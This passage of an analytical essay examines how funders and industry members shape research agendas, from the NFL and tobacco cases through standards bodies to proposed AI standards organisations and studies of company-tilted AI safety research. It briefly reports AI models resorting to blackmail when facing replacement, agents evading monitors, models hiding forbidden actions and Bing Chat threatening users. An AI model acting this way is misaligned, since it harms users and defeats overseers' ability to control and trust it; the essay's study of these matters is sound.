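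The two accounts sound more opposed than they are, since both say the league objected to the study. They disagree about whether a donor should have raised such objections and whether the objections carried weight because of its money. Worrying about a critic's bias isn't absurd, because a researcher who has taken a public position may find it hard to abandon. But a rival scientist could have raised the same worry without also deciding whether to pay for the study. The report's findings also come from only one party.

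The agreement ended in August 2017 with $16 million unspent, according to WGBH's *NFL, NIH End Partnership for Concussion Research With $16M Unspent* (2017). NIH said it would welcome a donation that left it broad freedom to choose the research. The NFL instead picked most of the projects itself. It gave $7.65 million each to a study of concussion in college athletes and military cadets and to an NIH-funded study of patients with head injuries, plus a smaller unrestricted grant to the part of NIH that studies ageing.

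The league therefore kept funding brain research and sent most of the money to large studies that also had government funding. Still, as the league described them, both studies centred on concussions and other identified head injuries. Research on the repeated smaller blows that players take in ordinary games could threaten football more, because better treatment of concussions would not address any harm from those blows. The neuropathologist Ann McKee, whose team found CTE in all but one of 111 NFL players' brains, wanted a long-term study of young people in collision sports but doubted that the league would fund it. She told NPR that the league paid only for research it approved of.

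If this was a veto, it was limited, because the league could withdraw its own money from Stern's study but couldn't stop NIH from spending public money on it.

### Is the vote the problem?

The signs of harm are clearest where research could damage the funders' own products, whether or not the funders had a vote. The football league had no vote when it objected, and neither did the sugar industry when it influenced the US government's programme on tooth decay. At the Center for Indoor Air Research, most of the projects that passed outside review still concerned something other than smoke. NSF's members have formal votes, often in proportion to what they pay, but they mostly use them on problems they share.

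These cases suggest that a threat to the funder's product matters more than the vote, but they are a poor sample. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco industry's documents and journalists exposed the football dispute, but few people would think to investigate a centre for fingerprint research. If NSF's members sometimes drop a question that would embarrass one of them, outsiders might never hear about it.

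When research does threaten the funders, giving them a vote probably makes the conflict of interest worse. The same companies paid for all the projects at the Center for Indoor Air Research, but the projects that executives chose served the industry better than those that went through outside review. If the football league had held enough votes, it could have turned the study down at an ordinary meeting and might have avoided a congressional investigation.

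Some companies have funded research without a vote on the projects, though they benefited in other ways. Tobacco companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on grants that outside scientists chose. Philip Morris also promised $15 million a year for 15 years to an institute led by the biologist Sydney Brenner, who said the money came with no strings attached. The Council for Tobacco Research named its most famous grantees when it defended itself before Congress, and an inquiry at Massachusetts General Hospital concluded that the council had exploited researchers' reputations without interfering in their work.

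The football league's conduct supports a weaker version of the argument, that a company may pledge money without getting a vote on the projects and then stop paying when the research goes against its interests. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and the motor industry, is a longer-running test of whether companies will keep paying when they can't choose the projects.

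### Which AI safety questions threaten their funders?

Some questions in AI safety are like the shared problems at NSF's centres. Every developer wants to stop thieves from copying its models and criminals from tricking its agents into leaking customers' data. The case for letting members vote is strongest for such problems, because members know a lot about them and have good reason to use the answers.

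Other questions are more like those about secondhand smoke, because the answers could reduce developers' sales, lead to new regulation or help people sue them. The same subject can include both kinds of question.

| Subject | Shared technical problem | Research on members' own harms |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | How can a monitor catch more of the agents that try to evade it? | How often do agents already on sale evade their monitors? |
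| Theft | How can developers protect their models? | Whose models could a skilled thief copy today? |
| Deception | Can researchers detect a lie from the activity inside a model? | How often does each company's product deceive its users? |
| Biological weapons | How can developers remove dangerous knowledge from a model? | Does a product already on sale help novices make a weapon? |
| Users' wellbeing | How can a chatbot recognise someone in distress? | Do people who talk to chatbots for hours a day end up worse off? |

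One way to classify research questions is by what the voting members would lose from the worst plausible answer. If a new method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model doesn't work, the members lose the money they spent on the project. But a developer may have to withdraw a product already on sale if a study finds that it helps novices make a biological weapon.

This method also shows where members' interests diverge. A developer whose products rarely deceive people might vote for a public comparison with its rivals, and so might the hospitals and insurers that buy AI, so that topic could win a vote even though it threatens some of the voters. A study of whether an entire type of product is too dangerous to sell would have no such support from the companies that sell it.

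Letting companies vote only on problems they share would still leave some room for agenda bias. Companies have reason to prefer safety research that also makes their products more reliable and easier to sell, so the fund might neglect dangers to people who never use the products, such as the victims of AI-assisted fraud.

A fund that treated the two kinds of question differently would also need someone to sort them, and a member could call a threatening question impractical or describe a convenient one as independent scrutiny. The Center for Indoor Air Research had separate routes for choosing projects, but the tobacco executives used theirs mainly for projects on tobacco smoke, the subject on which they had a conflict of interest.

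## How have standard-setting bodies dealt with members who buy influence?

A technical standard is a published set of requirements that products or tests must meet, and it can steer research without anyone voting on a research topic. If a standard for AI agents requires developers to report how often their agents delete files by mistake, developers will pay people to measure and reduce these errors. But if the standard doesn't mention agents that evade monitoring, developers can comply without studying that problem. The lack of a standard can matter too, as it did when US regulators had no agreed test for ranking foods by how much tooth decay they cause.

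Companies that sell a product usually help to write its standards, because they know the most about how it works and fails. They also gain or lose from the result, so standards bodies have had to manage conflicts of interest for much longer than AI safety funds. In two cases that reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s, companies used a safety standard to harm a competitor. In one, a group of companies bought memberships for people so that they could vote on the standard. In the other, a company had an executive on the relevant committee.

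### Packing a meeting

The National Fire Protection Association is a private US body whose members include companies, unions, insurers, firefighters and officials. It publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law with little or no change. Many insurers and inspectors also reject products that fall outside the code, which makes them hard to sell even where they are legal.

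In 1978 the company Carlon asked the association to approve its plastic conduit, the tubing that protects a building's electrical wires. Nearly all conduit was steel. Plastic was easier to bend and cheaper to install, but there were scientific grounds to fear it could give off toxic fumes in a fire. An expert panel initially rejected the proposal but approved it in December 1979 after Carlon supplied more findings and field demonstrations, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987). The need for the panel's approval gave Carlon a reason to produce this evidence.

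The proposal then went to the association's annual meeting in May 1980, where a simple majority of the members present could reject it. Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest US maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic. They recruited 230 people. Allied recruited 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director.

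Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. Few recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke against the proposal. The meeting voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to the panel. Without the 230 recruits, the steel companies would have lost 390 to 164.

The steel companies spent over $100,000 on the recruits' memberships and attendance, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), though the appeals court said Allied alone spent it. A jury later put Carlon's lost profits at $3.8 million, so the spending was roughly 3% of the loss it caused.

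Carlon appealed to the association's board, which found that Allied had got around the rules without breaking them. Carlon had asked plastics groups and others for support but had recruited no extra voters of its own. It learned only in mid-April that members could send the proposal back from the floor, too late for new members to join in time to vote. If Carlon had known earlier, the association's decision on the safety of plastic conduit might have depended on which industry paid for more voters to attend.

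### What *Allied Tube* settled

Carlon's parent company, Indian Head, sued Allied under the Sherman Act, the main US law against restricting competition. The jury found that Allied had followed the association's rules and had acted partly out of a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. It also found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restricted trade.

The trial judge overturned the verdict because US law lets companies lobby the government together, even when they want to hurt a competitor. The judge reasoned that influencing the code was a form of lobbying because so many governments adopt it. The appeals court disagreed and restored the verdict.

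The Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's decision by seven votes to two. It held that the protection for lobbying doesn't cover a company that has an economic interest in a private association's product standard and uses decision-making power to shape it. Such a company can be liable for the harm that the standard itself does in the market, apart from the effects of any law that adopts it. Following the association's rules is not enough to avoid liability, because the rules may lack safeguards against members with an economic interest in restricting competition.

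The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished voting from persuasion. Allied could present accurate evidence against plastic to an impartial standards body and lobby governments directly, but it could not fill the body with voters who shared its financial interest. Allied's lawyer conceded that the protection for lobbying would not have applied if the association had given steel companies a veto over changes to the code.

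The Court declined to set out competition rules for private standard-setting or to review whether Allied's conduct had broken the Sherman Act. It also didn't decide who would be liable if a government adopted a skewed standard as law, because Carlon had won no damages for that. Justice White, dissenting, objected that people who help write safety codes could now be sued over the codes' effects on competition.

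The ruling probably offers little protection against agenda bias. Carlon could sue because it had lost sales, but when the four developers in the imaginary fund voted down research on agents that evade monitoring, no competitor necessarily lost anything. Someone harmed years later by such an agent would have to show that the missing study would have prevented the harm.

A delay can also do lasting damage even if the body later reverses its decision. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. If an AI safety standard took that long to include a new test, developers might already be several generations past the systems the test was designed for.

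### Answering one's own letter

In the other case, a company got what it wanted without a vote. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 US states had adopted by the time of the case. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode.

A company called McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 its competitor Hydrolevel, whose device included a time delay, won over an important customer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what happened next:

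1. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin.
2. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it to ASME.
3. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who could answer it without consulting the subcommittee by treating the reply as unofficial.
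4. Hardin wrote that a time delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.
5. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed to meet the code.

The reply was wrong about the engineering. A device with a delay could still cut off the fuel in time if the installer placed it high enough above the minimum water level.

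Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By the time the subcommittee considered the complaint, James had become its chairman. In June 1972, ASME told Hydrolevel that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but it added a warning about them that James had suggested, and customers remained reluctant to buy.

After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the dispute in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and concluded that everyone had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped to write the original letter. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything for salvage value except the lawsuit.

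ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved its officers' actions or they had acted in its interests. The Supreme Court held instead that a standards body is liable when people who appear to speak for it use that authority to break competition law, even if they do so only to benefit their employers. If liability depended on approval, a body could protect itself by not finding out what its committees were doing. *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability*, a law journal comment on the case, describes the ruling as extending the reach of competition law.

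The ruling gave standards bodies a financial reason to supervise their committees but set no rules for doing so. Requiring officers to declare their interests might not have been enough, since ASME could easily have known whom James worked for. A more useful rule would have barred James and Hardin from handling a question about a competitor's product and required someone else to check the answer.

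An AI standards body could have the same weakness. Suppose its standard requires "adequate" monitoring of agents, and a committee chaired by a developer's employee decides what counts as adequate. The employee could approve the developer's own method, which would give researchers less reason to look for a better one. Counting the votes on the original standard would not reveal this influence.

### Balance rules

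The usual safeguard is a balance rule. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write US standards, asks them to divide committee members into categories such as producers, users and people with a general interest. Under its long-standing test, no category should make up more than one-third of a committee that works on safety standards, or a majority of a committee that works on other standards.

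Under the stricter limit, producers need more allies to approve a weak safety standard. On a committee of twelve with four AI developers, four business customers and four members from universities and charities, the developers would need three allies to win a simple majority. If there were six developers, as the ordinary limit would allow, they would need only one.

Blocking a standard is easier. If this committee needed a two-thirds majority to approve a standard, four developers and one ally could block it. The ally might be a business customer that sells products built on one of the developers' models. It would count as a user, but a strict standard could raise its costs too.

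When Allied packed the fire association's annual meeting, the association already had a balance rule that barred any single interest from holding more than one-third of the seats on an expert panel. The panel approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, but the annual meeting had no such limit and could send the proposal back.

Even a one-third limit at the meeting might not have changed the result, because the 230 recruits cast about 29% of the 784 votes. The other voters favoured the plastic conduit by more than two to one, but enough of them opposed it for the recruits to win. A limit of one vote per company would have helped more, by reducing Allied's own staff to a single vote, though its independent sales agents might still have voted separately.

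The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends the participation of people with a financial interest if the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests and tries in good faith to be fair to all. Some people argue for excluding anyone with such an interest, but the society's position is reasonable because excluding companies would also exclude much of the knowledge of how products fail. Good faith is hard to verify, though, and the ASME case shows how long a breach can stay hidden.

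A balanced committee also needs members who have time to attend. A company can pay an engineer to spend months on a standard, while a small charity may have to choose between the committee and its other work. The appeals court in the conduit case cited a 1978 law review article which warned that private standards bodies may not include enough consumers, workers and small businesses. The court added that even a body that tries to serve the public will see the public interest from its own members' point of view.

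### Votes by turnover in Europe

ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, admits companies as direct members. A company's dues, and its share of the votes when ETSI holds a weighted vote, depend on its turnover in the relevant business. A company therefore cannot buy as many votes as it wants, but a large company gets more than a small one, and a corporate group may have several subsidiaries that are members. Large companies also have more power than their weights suggest if they vote together.

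The European Commission complained in its 2022 strategy on standards that some multinationals had more votes at ETSI than the organisations representing entire groups of stakeholders. The EU then adopted Regulation 2022/2480, which has applied since July 2023. It covers standards that the Commission formally requests, usually to support EU law. Only representatives of national standards bodies can now make three kinds of decision about them:

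- whether to accept or refuse the Commission's request
- whether to accept the new work items needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard

The first two of these decisions set the agenda. If the Commission asked ETSI for a standard on how to test whether AI agents evade monitoring, large developers could not use their weighted votes to refuse the request or reject the necessary work. If the rule covered only the final vote, they could still block the standard before it reached that vote.

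Companies still have other kinds of influence. Their engineers can draft the text, and national bodies also have company members. A country with few AI experts may have to rely on a developer's staff for advice, and a government may have its own reasons to protect a national company. The regulation also doesn't apply to work that ETSI starts without a request from the Commission.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

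A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes most of the standards that support the EU's AI Act. The Act sets broad requirements, such as that high-risk AI systems be accurate and robust, and the standards are supposed to specify how a company can meet them. Once the EU has officially recognised a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The committee therefore has a large influence on what companies will pay to measure.

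In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the 143 members of the committee, known as JTC 21. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. If those members all counted as one interest category, they would exceed ANSI's limits for both safety standards and other standards.

But the 55% is a share of people, and the national standards bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC cast the formal votes. The count also groups companies with different interests. A hospital supplier that buys an AI model may want its developer to disclose more, and a consultancy may profit from stricter rules because its clients will need more help. The figure is better evidence of who has the staff to take part than of who controls the result.

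Participation still matters because participants decide which tests to include and how to define them before the formal vote. National bodies can reject a draft that omits an important test, but they may be reluctant to after years of work, especially if companies are waiting for a standard. A more informative study would compare the tests that each kind of member proposed with those in the final text.

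### The Appia Foundation

In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a newer body, the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications for checking whether AI systems meet international standards and legal frameworks. The Linux Foundation hosts Appia through its Joint Development Foundation, which provides legal structures and staff for such projects.

Appia's 13 initial members are all companies, with no university, consumer group or government agency among them. They include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, manufacturers such as Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric, and the payments company Mastercard. Three others, Armilla AI, Naaia and Nemko, have an interest in insuring AI systems, checking them or helping companies comply with rules.

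The Linux Foundation describes Appia as neutrally governed, but the announcement of Appia includes no rules on fees, board seats or votes. It's unclear whether every member has an equal vote or whether some can pay for more influence, as members of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation can. Appia's specifications will be public, so outsiders will at least be able to see what they leave out.

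Whether the 13 members would satisfy a balance rule depends on how they are classified. If only Google, Microsoft and OpenAI count as producers, then producers are less than a quarter of the members, well below a one-third limit. But Siemens and several others sell products that contain AI, so they could count as producers as well as users, which might give producers a clear majority.

Appia's members have some opposing interests. An insurer that underestimates the risk of an AI system may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to want demanding tests. Armilla's chief executive said in the announcement that credible shared criteria would make AI systems easier to insure. But an insurer may care less about harms its policies don't cover, such as a gradual loss of privacy across a population.

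Any gap in the specifications could spread from suppliers to their customers. Under Appia's design, a supplier that shows its component meets the relevant requirements can pass the evidence on to its customers, who don't have to repeat the assessment. Suppose a developer shows that its model meets every requirement, but none covers deceiving users. A bank could build a chatbot on the model and reuse the developer's evidence, and a regulator could find the paperwork complete, without anyone having tested for deception. Reusing evidence avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it makes the choice of requirements more important.

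### A self-regulator for frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led AI standards body in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

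Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight of their planned standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

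As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched the Standards Authority or published rules for its board, funding or voting. Its enforcement powers are also unclear. The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

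According to 金融界, the Standards Authority would set rules for reporting incidents, decide what qualifications auditors need and support outside safety testing of models before companies release them. It would also turn the companies' voluntary safety promises into specific standards. The planners were still discussing whether it should test models itself, as a centre in the US Department of Commerce does now.

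Each of these tasks could influence research. Suppose the incident rules required a company to report an AI agent that broke out of a test environment, but not one that tried and failed. Researchers would have no shared data on failed attempts, which might have warned them of a later success. Or suppose auditors needed experience at a frontier developer to qualify. Many auditors would then be former employees of frontier developers. That experience is useful, so the rule could look sensible even if it narrowed the questions auditors asked.

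### How FINRA differs

FINRA's members fund it and help govern it, but its by-laws require more public governors than industry governors on its board. Brokerage firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. Large firms pay higher fees than small ones but cannot use that money to take over the small firms' seats.

FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, so if brokers persuaded FINRA to drop an inconvenient requirement, the SEC could block the change. The SEC can also change the rules itself and hear appeals from firms that FINRA punishes.

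Brokers cannot easily threaten to leave FINRA, because US law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to it. A voluntary AI body would lack this protection. If the Standards Authority adopted a test that one of its founders disliked, the founder could resign and keep selling its models. The other two founders would then have to choose between a stricter standard that covered fewer models and a weaker one that covered more.

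Some large developers may never join the proposed AI standards body. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If companies outside the body could release models without its tests, members might argue that strict standards only helped their competitors.

Stan reports that two of the plan's critics are Bill Gates, who considers self-regulation insufficient for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, who has also criticised it. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains more broadly that a few executives and officials are making decisions about AI in private, without political accountability. Austin argues that any system for governing AI should be representative, transparent and accountable. A board with one seat for each founder would not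 meet those criteria, even if its members understood the technology well.

The argument for the plan is that the realistic alternative may be no common standard at all. The companies sought federal oversight, but the government failed to agree on it. Common rules for incidents could produce data that nobody collects now, and turning vague promises into standards would let outsiders check whether companies kept them. In July, before the federal plan stalled, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the success of a FINRA-style body would depend on its design.

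Operating without the government may also expose the companies to lawsuits. In the conduit case, the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that no government had given the fire association official authority and that some of its decision-makers had reasons to restrict competition. If the Standards Authority required tests that only the richest developers could afford, a smaller competitor might sue. That risk would discourage the founders from using standards to shut out rivals, but it would do little to stop them from omitting tests that all three wanted to avoid.

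Copying FINRA's board rule would help only partly. If the three founders each had a seat and there were no other industry members, the rule would require at least four public members. On a board of seven, founders who voted together would need to persuade only one public member to win a majority. Much would depend on who chose the public members and on whether anyone outside the board could add a test the board had left out.

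## Is AI safety research tilted toward the interests of its funders?

The planned Standards Authority has no record yet, but AI companies and universities have published thousands of papers whose topics anyone can check. If commercial interests shape the research agenda, company researchers should publish less than independent ones on questions whose answers could cost their employers money.

### What companies and universities publish

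*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison, using 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. The team searched titles and abstracts for safety-related words such as "risk" and "oversight", then had an OpenAI model check the results. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got partial credit.

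About 16% of companies' published work was on safety, compared with about 12% of universities'. The companies concentrated on testing and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), which mostly happen before a model is released. Universities did most of the research on bias, such as a model treating job applicants differently by race.

The team also searched all the papers, not only the safety ones, for eight subjects that matter once people are using a model. These subjects accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" such risks. But the gap varies a lot by subject. Dividing the team's counts by each group's total output gives these rates:

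| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addictive features and gaming of training goals | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| False statements and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published much less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance. They published about as often as universities on audits, copyright and manipulative behaviour, where a bad finding might expose a company to lawsuits or regulation. They wrote about false statements and coding errors twice as often as universities did.

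That last figure doesn't rule out commercial influence, because a model that makes things up is hard to sell, so its developer wants the problem fixed. The developer might be less keen on a study of how much its model's errors have already cost customers. A keyword search doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of paper.

Seven of the eight company figures also represent fewer than ten papers each, so a few more papers could change the results. Many of the papers aren't about harm, since only 26% of those on medicine and 18% of those on finance counted as safety research. A company with few papers on finance may therefore just have little interest in finance.

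Neither group published any papers on chatbot addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, even though families had begun suing the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to teenagers. A profit motive could explain why companies avoided the subject, but it doesn't easily explain why universities did.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts possible future catastrophes ahead of present harms. They argue for both causes without testing either, and they recorded where authors worked but not who funded the research. If profit were the main cause, we would expect universities to fill the gaps. Universities did so only partly, and their split between research on pre-release and post-release testing was about the same as that of companies. This suggests that something common to both groups, such as a shared outlook or the difficulty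 of the work, explains much of the pattern.

The study is also limited to what companies chose to publish. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it was holding back research for competitive reasons. A company that studies misinformation closely but keeps the results to itself hasn't neglected the subject, even though outsiders can't use those results.

Strauss and colleagues are themselves advocates. They work on the AI Disclosures Project and recommend that companies disclose more data about how people use their models. That is no reason to doubt their counts, but the counts alone can't show that a subject is neglected, because that also depends on how much research it deserves.

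### Company authors and company money

Universities may also be a poor comparison group, because many of their researchers work with companies. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on language technology, about 28% of which had at least one author from a company. That share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still over a third in 2024. Nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had authors from outside industry.

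Bosten and Kleinberg count every paper with a company author as a conflict of interest. This stretches the term to include, for example, an engineer who publishes a faster way to translate Finnish. The term fits better when the paper is about whether the employer's product is safe. Bosten and Kleinberg accept that other definitions are reasonable. They did not examine whether papers with company authors covered different topics or reached different conclusions.

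*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) tracks who funded papers rather than who employed their authors, using the funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten top AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded an average of 10%, public and nonprofit bodies funded 51%, and the rest named no funder.

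These figures are a minimum, because company employees may not think to acknowledge their salary as funding, and some leading developers publish mostly on their own websites. Even so, companies funded only about 11% of papers at the two language-technology conferences in the sample. Far more researchers seem to write papers with company staff than acknowledge company money, so a rule that covered only grants would miss most of the contact between universities and industry.

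Company research is also cited more. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of those that named no funder. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Citations can shape a research agenda even without funding, because new doctoral students often start from highly cited papers. But people may cite company papers because they are good, or because only a company could afford the experiment.

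Gnewuch and Ruas also describe company-funded research as insular because it preferentially cites other company-funded papers. The preference is only about 2%, and it might not come from loyalty to industry. People who study very large models will cite each other, and many of them work with companies.

Neither study shows that company ties changed what anyone studied. Bosten and Kleinberg have released their data and suggest testing this by comparing researchers' papers before and after they join a company. If a researcher moved from studying harms to studying performance soon after joining, while similar colleagues who stayed at the university did not, that would be much better evidence than any count of affiliations.

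### The tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on health research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the opening of that comparison, which describes an imagined scene in which the world's largest health policy conference discusses tobacco in December 2019, with tobacco companies funding many of the speakers and much of the event. The scene alludes to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that most of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for or received money from a large technology company.

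With "at some point" as the standard, a small award ten years ago counts as much as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory. Computer scientists also have ordinary reasons for ties with technology companies, which hire their students and own the computers they need. AI has uses in medicine and science that cigarettes never had, so a fair research agenda would include plenty of work that companies like. The tobacco comparison is more useful as a warning about who pays the people expected to judge a product than as evidence that AI companies have behaved like tobacco companies.

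Casper and colleagues argue that an industry facing regulation can benefit both by shaping the evidence and by insisting that governments wait for more of it. They point to a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not list. The corrected article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name those affiliations. This is a clear failure of disclosure, but it doesn't show that the ties affected the argument, which many people without such ties also accept.

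Another of their examples is Bing Chat, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Only Microsoft could say what caused the threats. It fixed the problem but never published an explanation, so other developers couldn't learn from the mistake.

Social media may be a closer precedent than tobacco. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that technology companies withhold unfavourable internal research, publish selectively and fund researchers whose interests suit them. Meta, for example, produced a study that attributed political polarisation more to users than to its algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. Such research can be sound and useful, but it directs attention to what users do and away from how companies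 design their products, much as Coca-Cola's funding directed attention to exercise.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compare the statistical standards used in different studies of Meta's platforms. One internal study of users' wellbeing used a loose test to identify benefits. Joint studies with academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter one, under which a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was not statistically significant, though it would have been under the looser test. The difference may be innocent, since stricter tests are good practice when researchers check many outcomes at once, but it made benefits easier to find than harms.

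These papers argue from examples chosen by people who were already suspicious of companies. Some of the facts are also disputed. Four Meta staff told the US Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children, while Meta said any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Leaks show that companies sometimes hide research, but nobody outside a company can count the studies it never released.

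### Hard questions and awkward findings

Some topics get little attention because the research is slow and expensive. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about studies with human participants. Such studies are the obvious way to learn whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it. Researchers of every kind wanted to do more of them than they did. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4, the biggest obstacles were lack of time (2.6), lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). Fears about careers and publication scored about 1.

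One interviewee had planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but lost a major grant and could not run it. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A funder could pay for 300 such papers with the money for that one human study, so cheaper work could displace human studies even if nobody opposes them.

Cost doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because $300,000 is trivial for a frontier developer. Whether a topic is too expensive depends partly on whether anyone with money wants the answer. We can't tell from the survey how often sponsors discourage such work, because its list of obstacles didn't include pressure from a sponsor. Some interviewees did worry about industry. A manager at a nonprofit said that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business reason to make their models look robust.

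Companies sometimes pay for research that makes their products look bad. Anthropic funds fellowships in AI safety, and one of the resulting projects found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. In another, fellows found that one model can pass harmful tendencies to another through seemingly unrelated training data, even after researchers filter the data. This happened only when the two models shared a base model, but developers often train new models on the output of old ones.

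Anthropic's own staff also investigate its models' misconduct. The company's interpretability team studies what happens inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the team has turned from long-term science to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude, Anthropic's model, and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Another is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read this reasoning may catch less.

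These findings show that companies fund some unflattering research, but publishing them does a developer fairly little harm. The blackmail study covered several companies' models, so no rival gained much from it, and a reputation for candour can attract customers and staff. Lindsey's team is also working on problems that every developer wants to solve, such as how to detect hidden intentions in a model. A harder test would be whether a company pays outsiders to study how often its current products harm people, and lets them publish the results.

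### What new researchers learn to study

Fellowships that match newcomers with experienced mentors can influence the research agenda years before those newcomers apply for their own grants. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg treats each project as a bet on where the field should go. Garg collected the public project and mentor lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each entry by theme. Counting entries by theme can show which topics newcomers are likely to meet, but a popular theme could reflect the mentors' interests as easily as the funders'.

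In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS said it planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance", support mentors in AI governance and set up an advisory board to help select mentors. Interpretability may have dominated because many good mentors happened to work on it. Each project may be a sensible choice on its own, so a programme's staff can only notice this kind of skew by looking at all their projects together.

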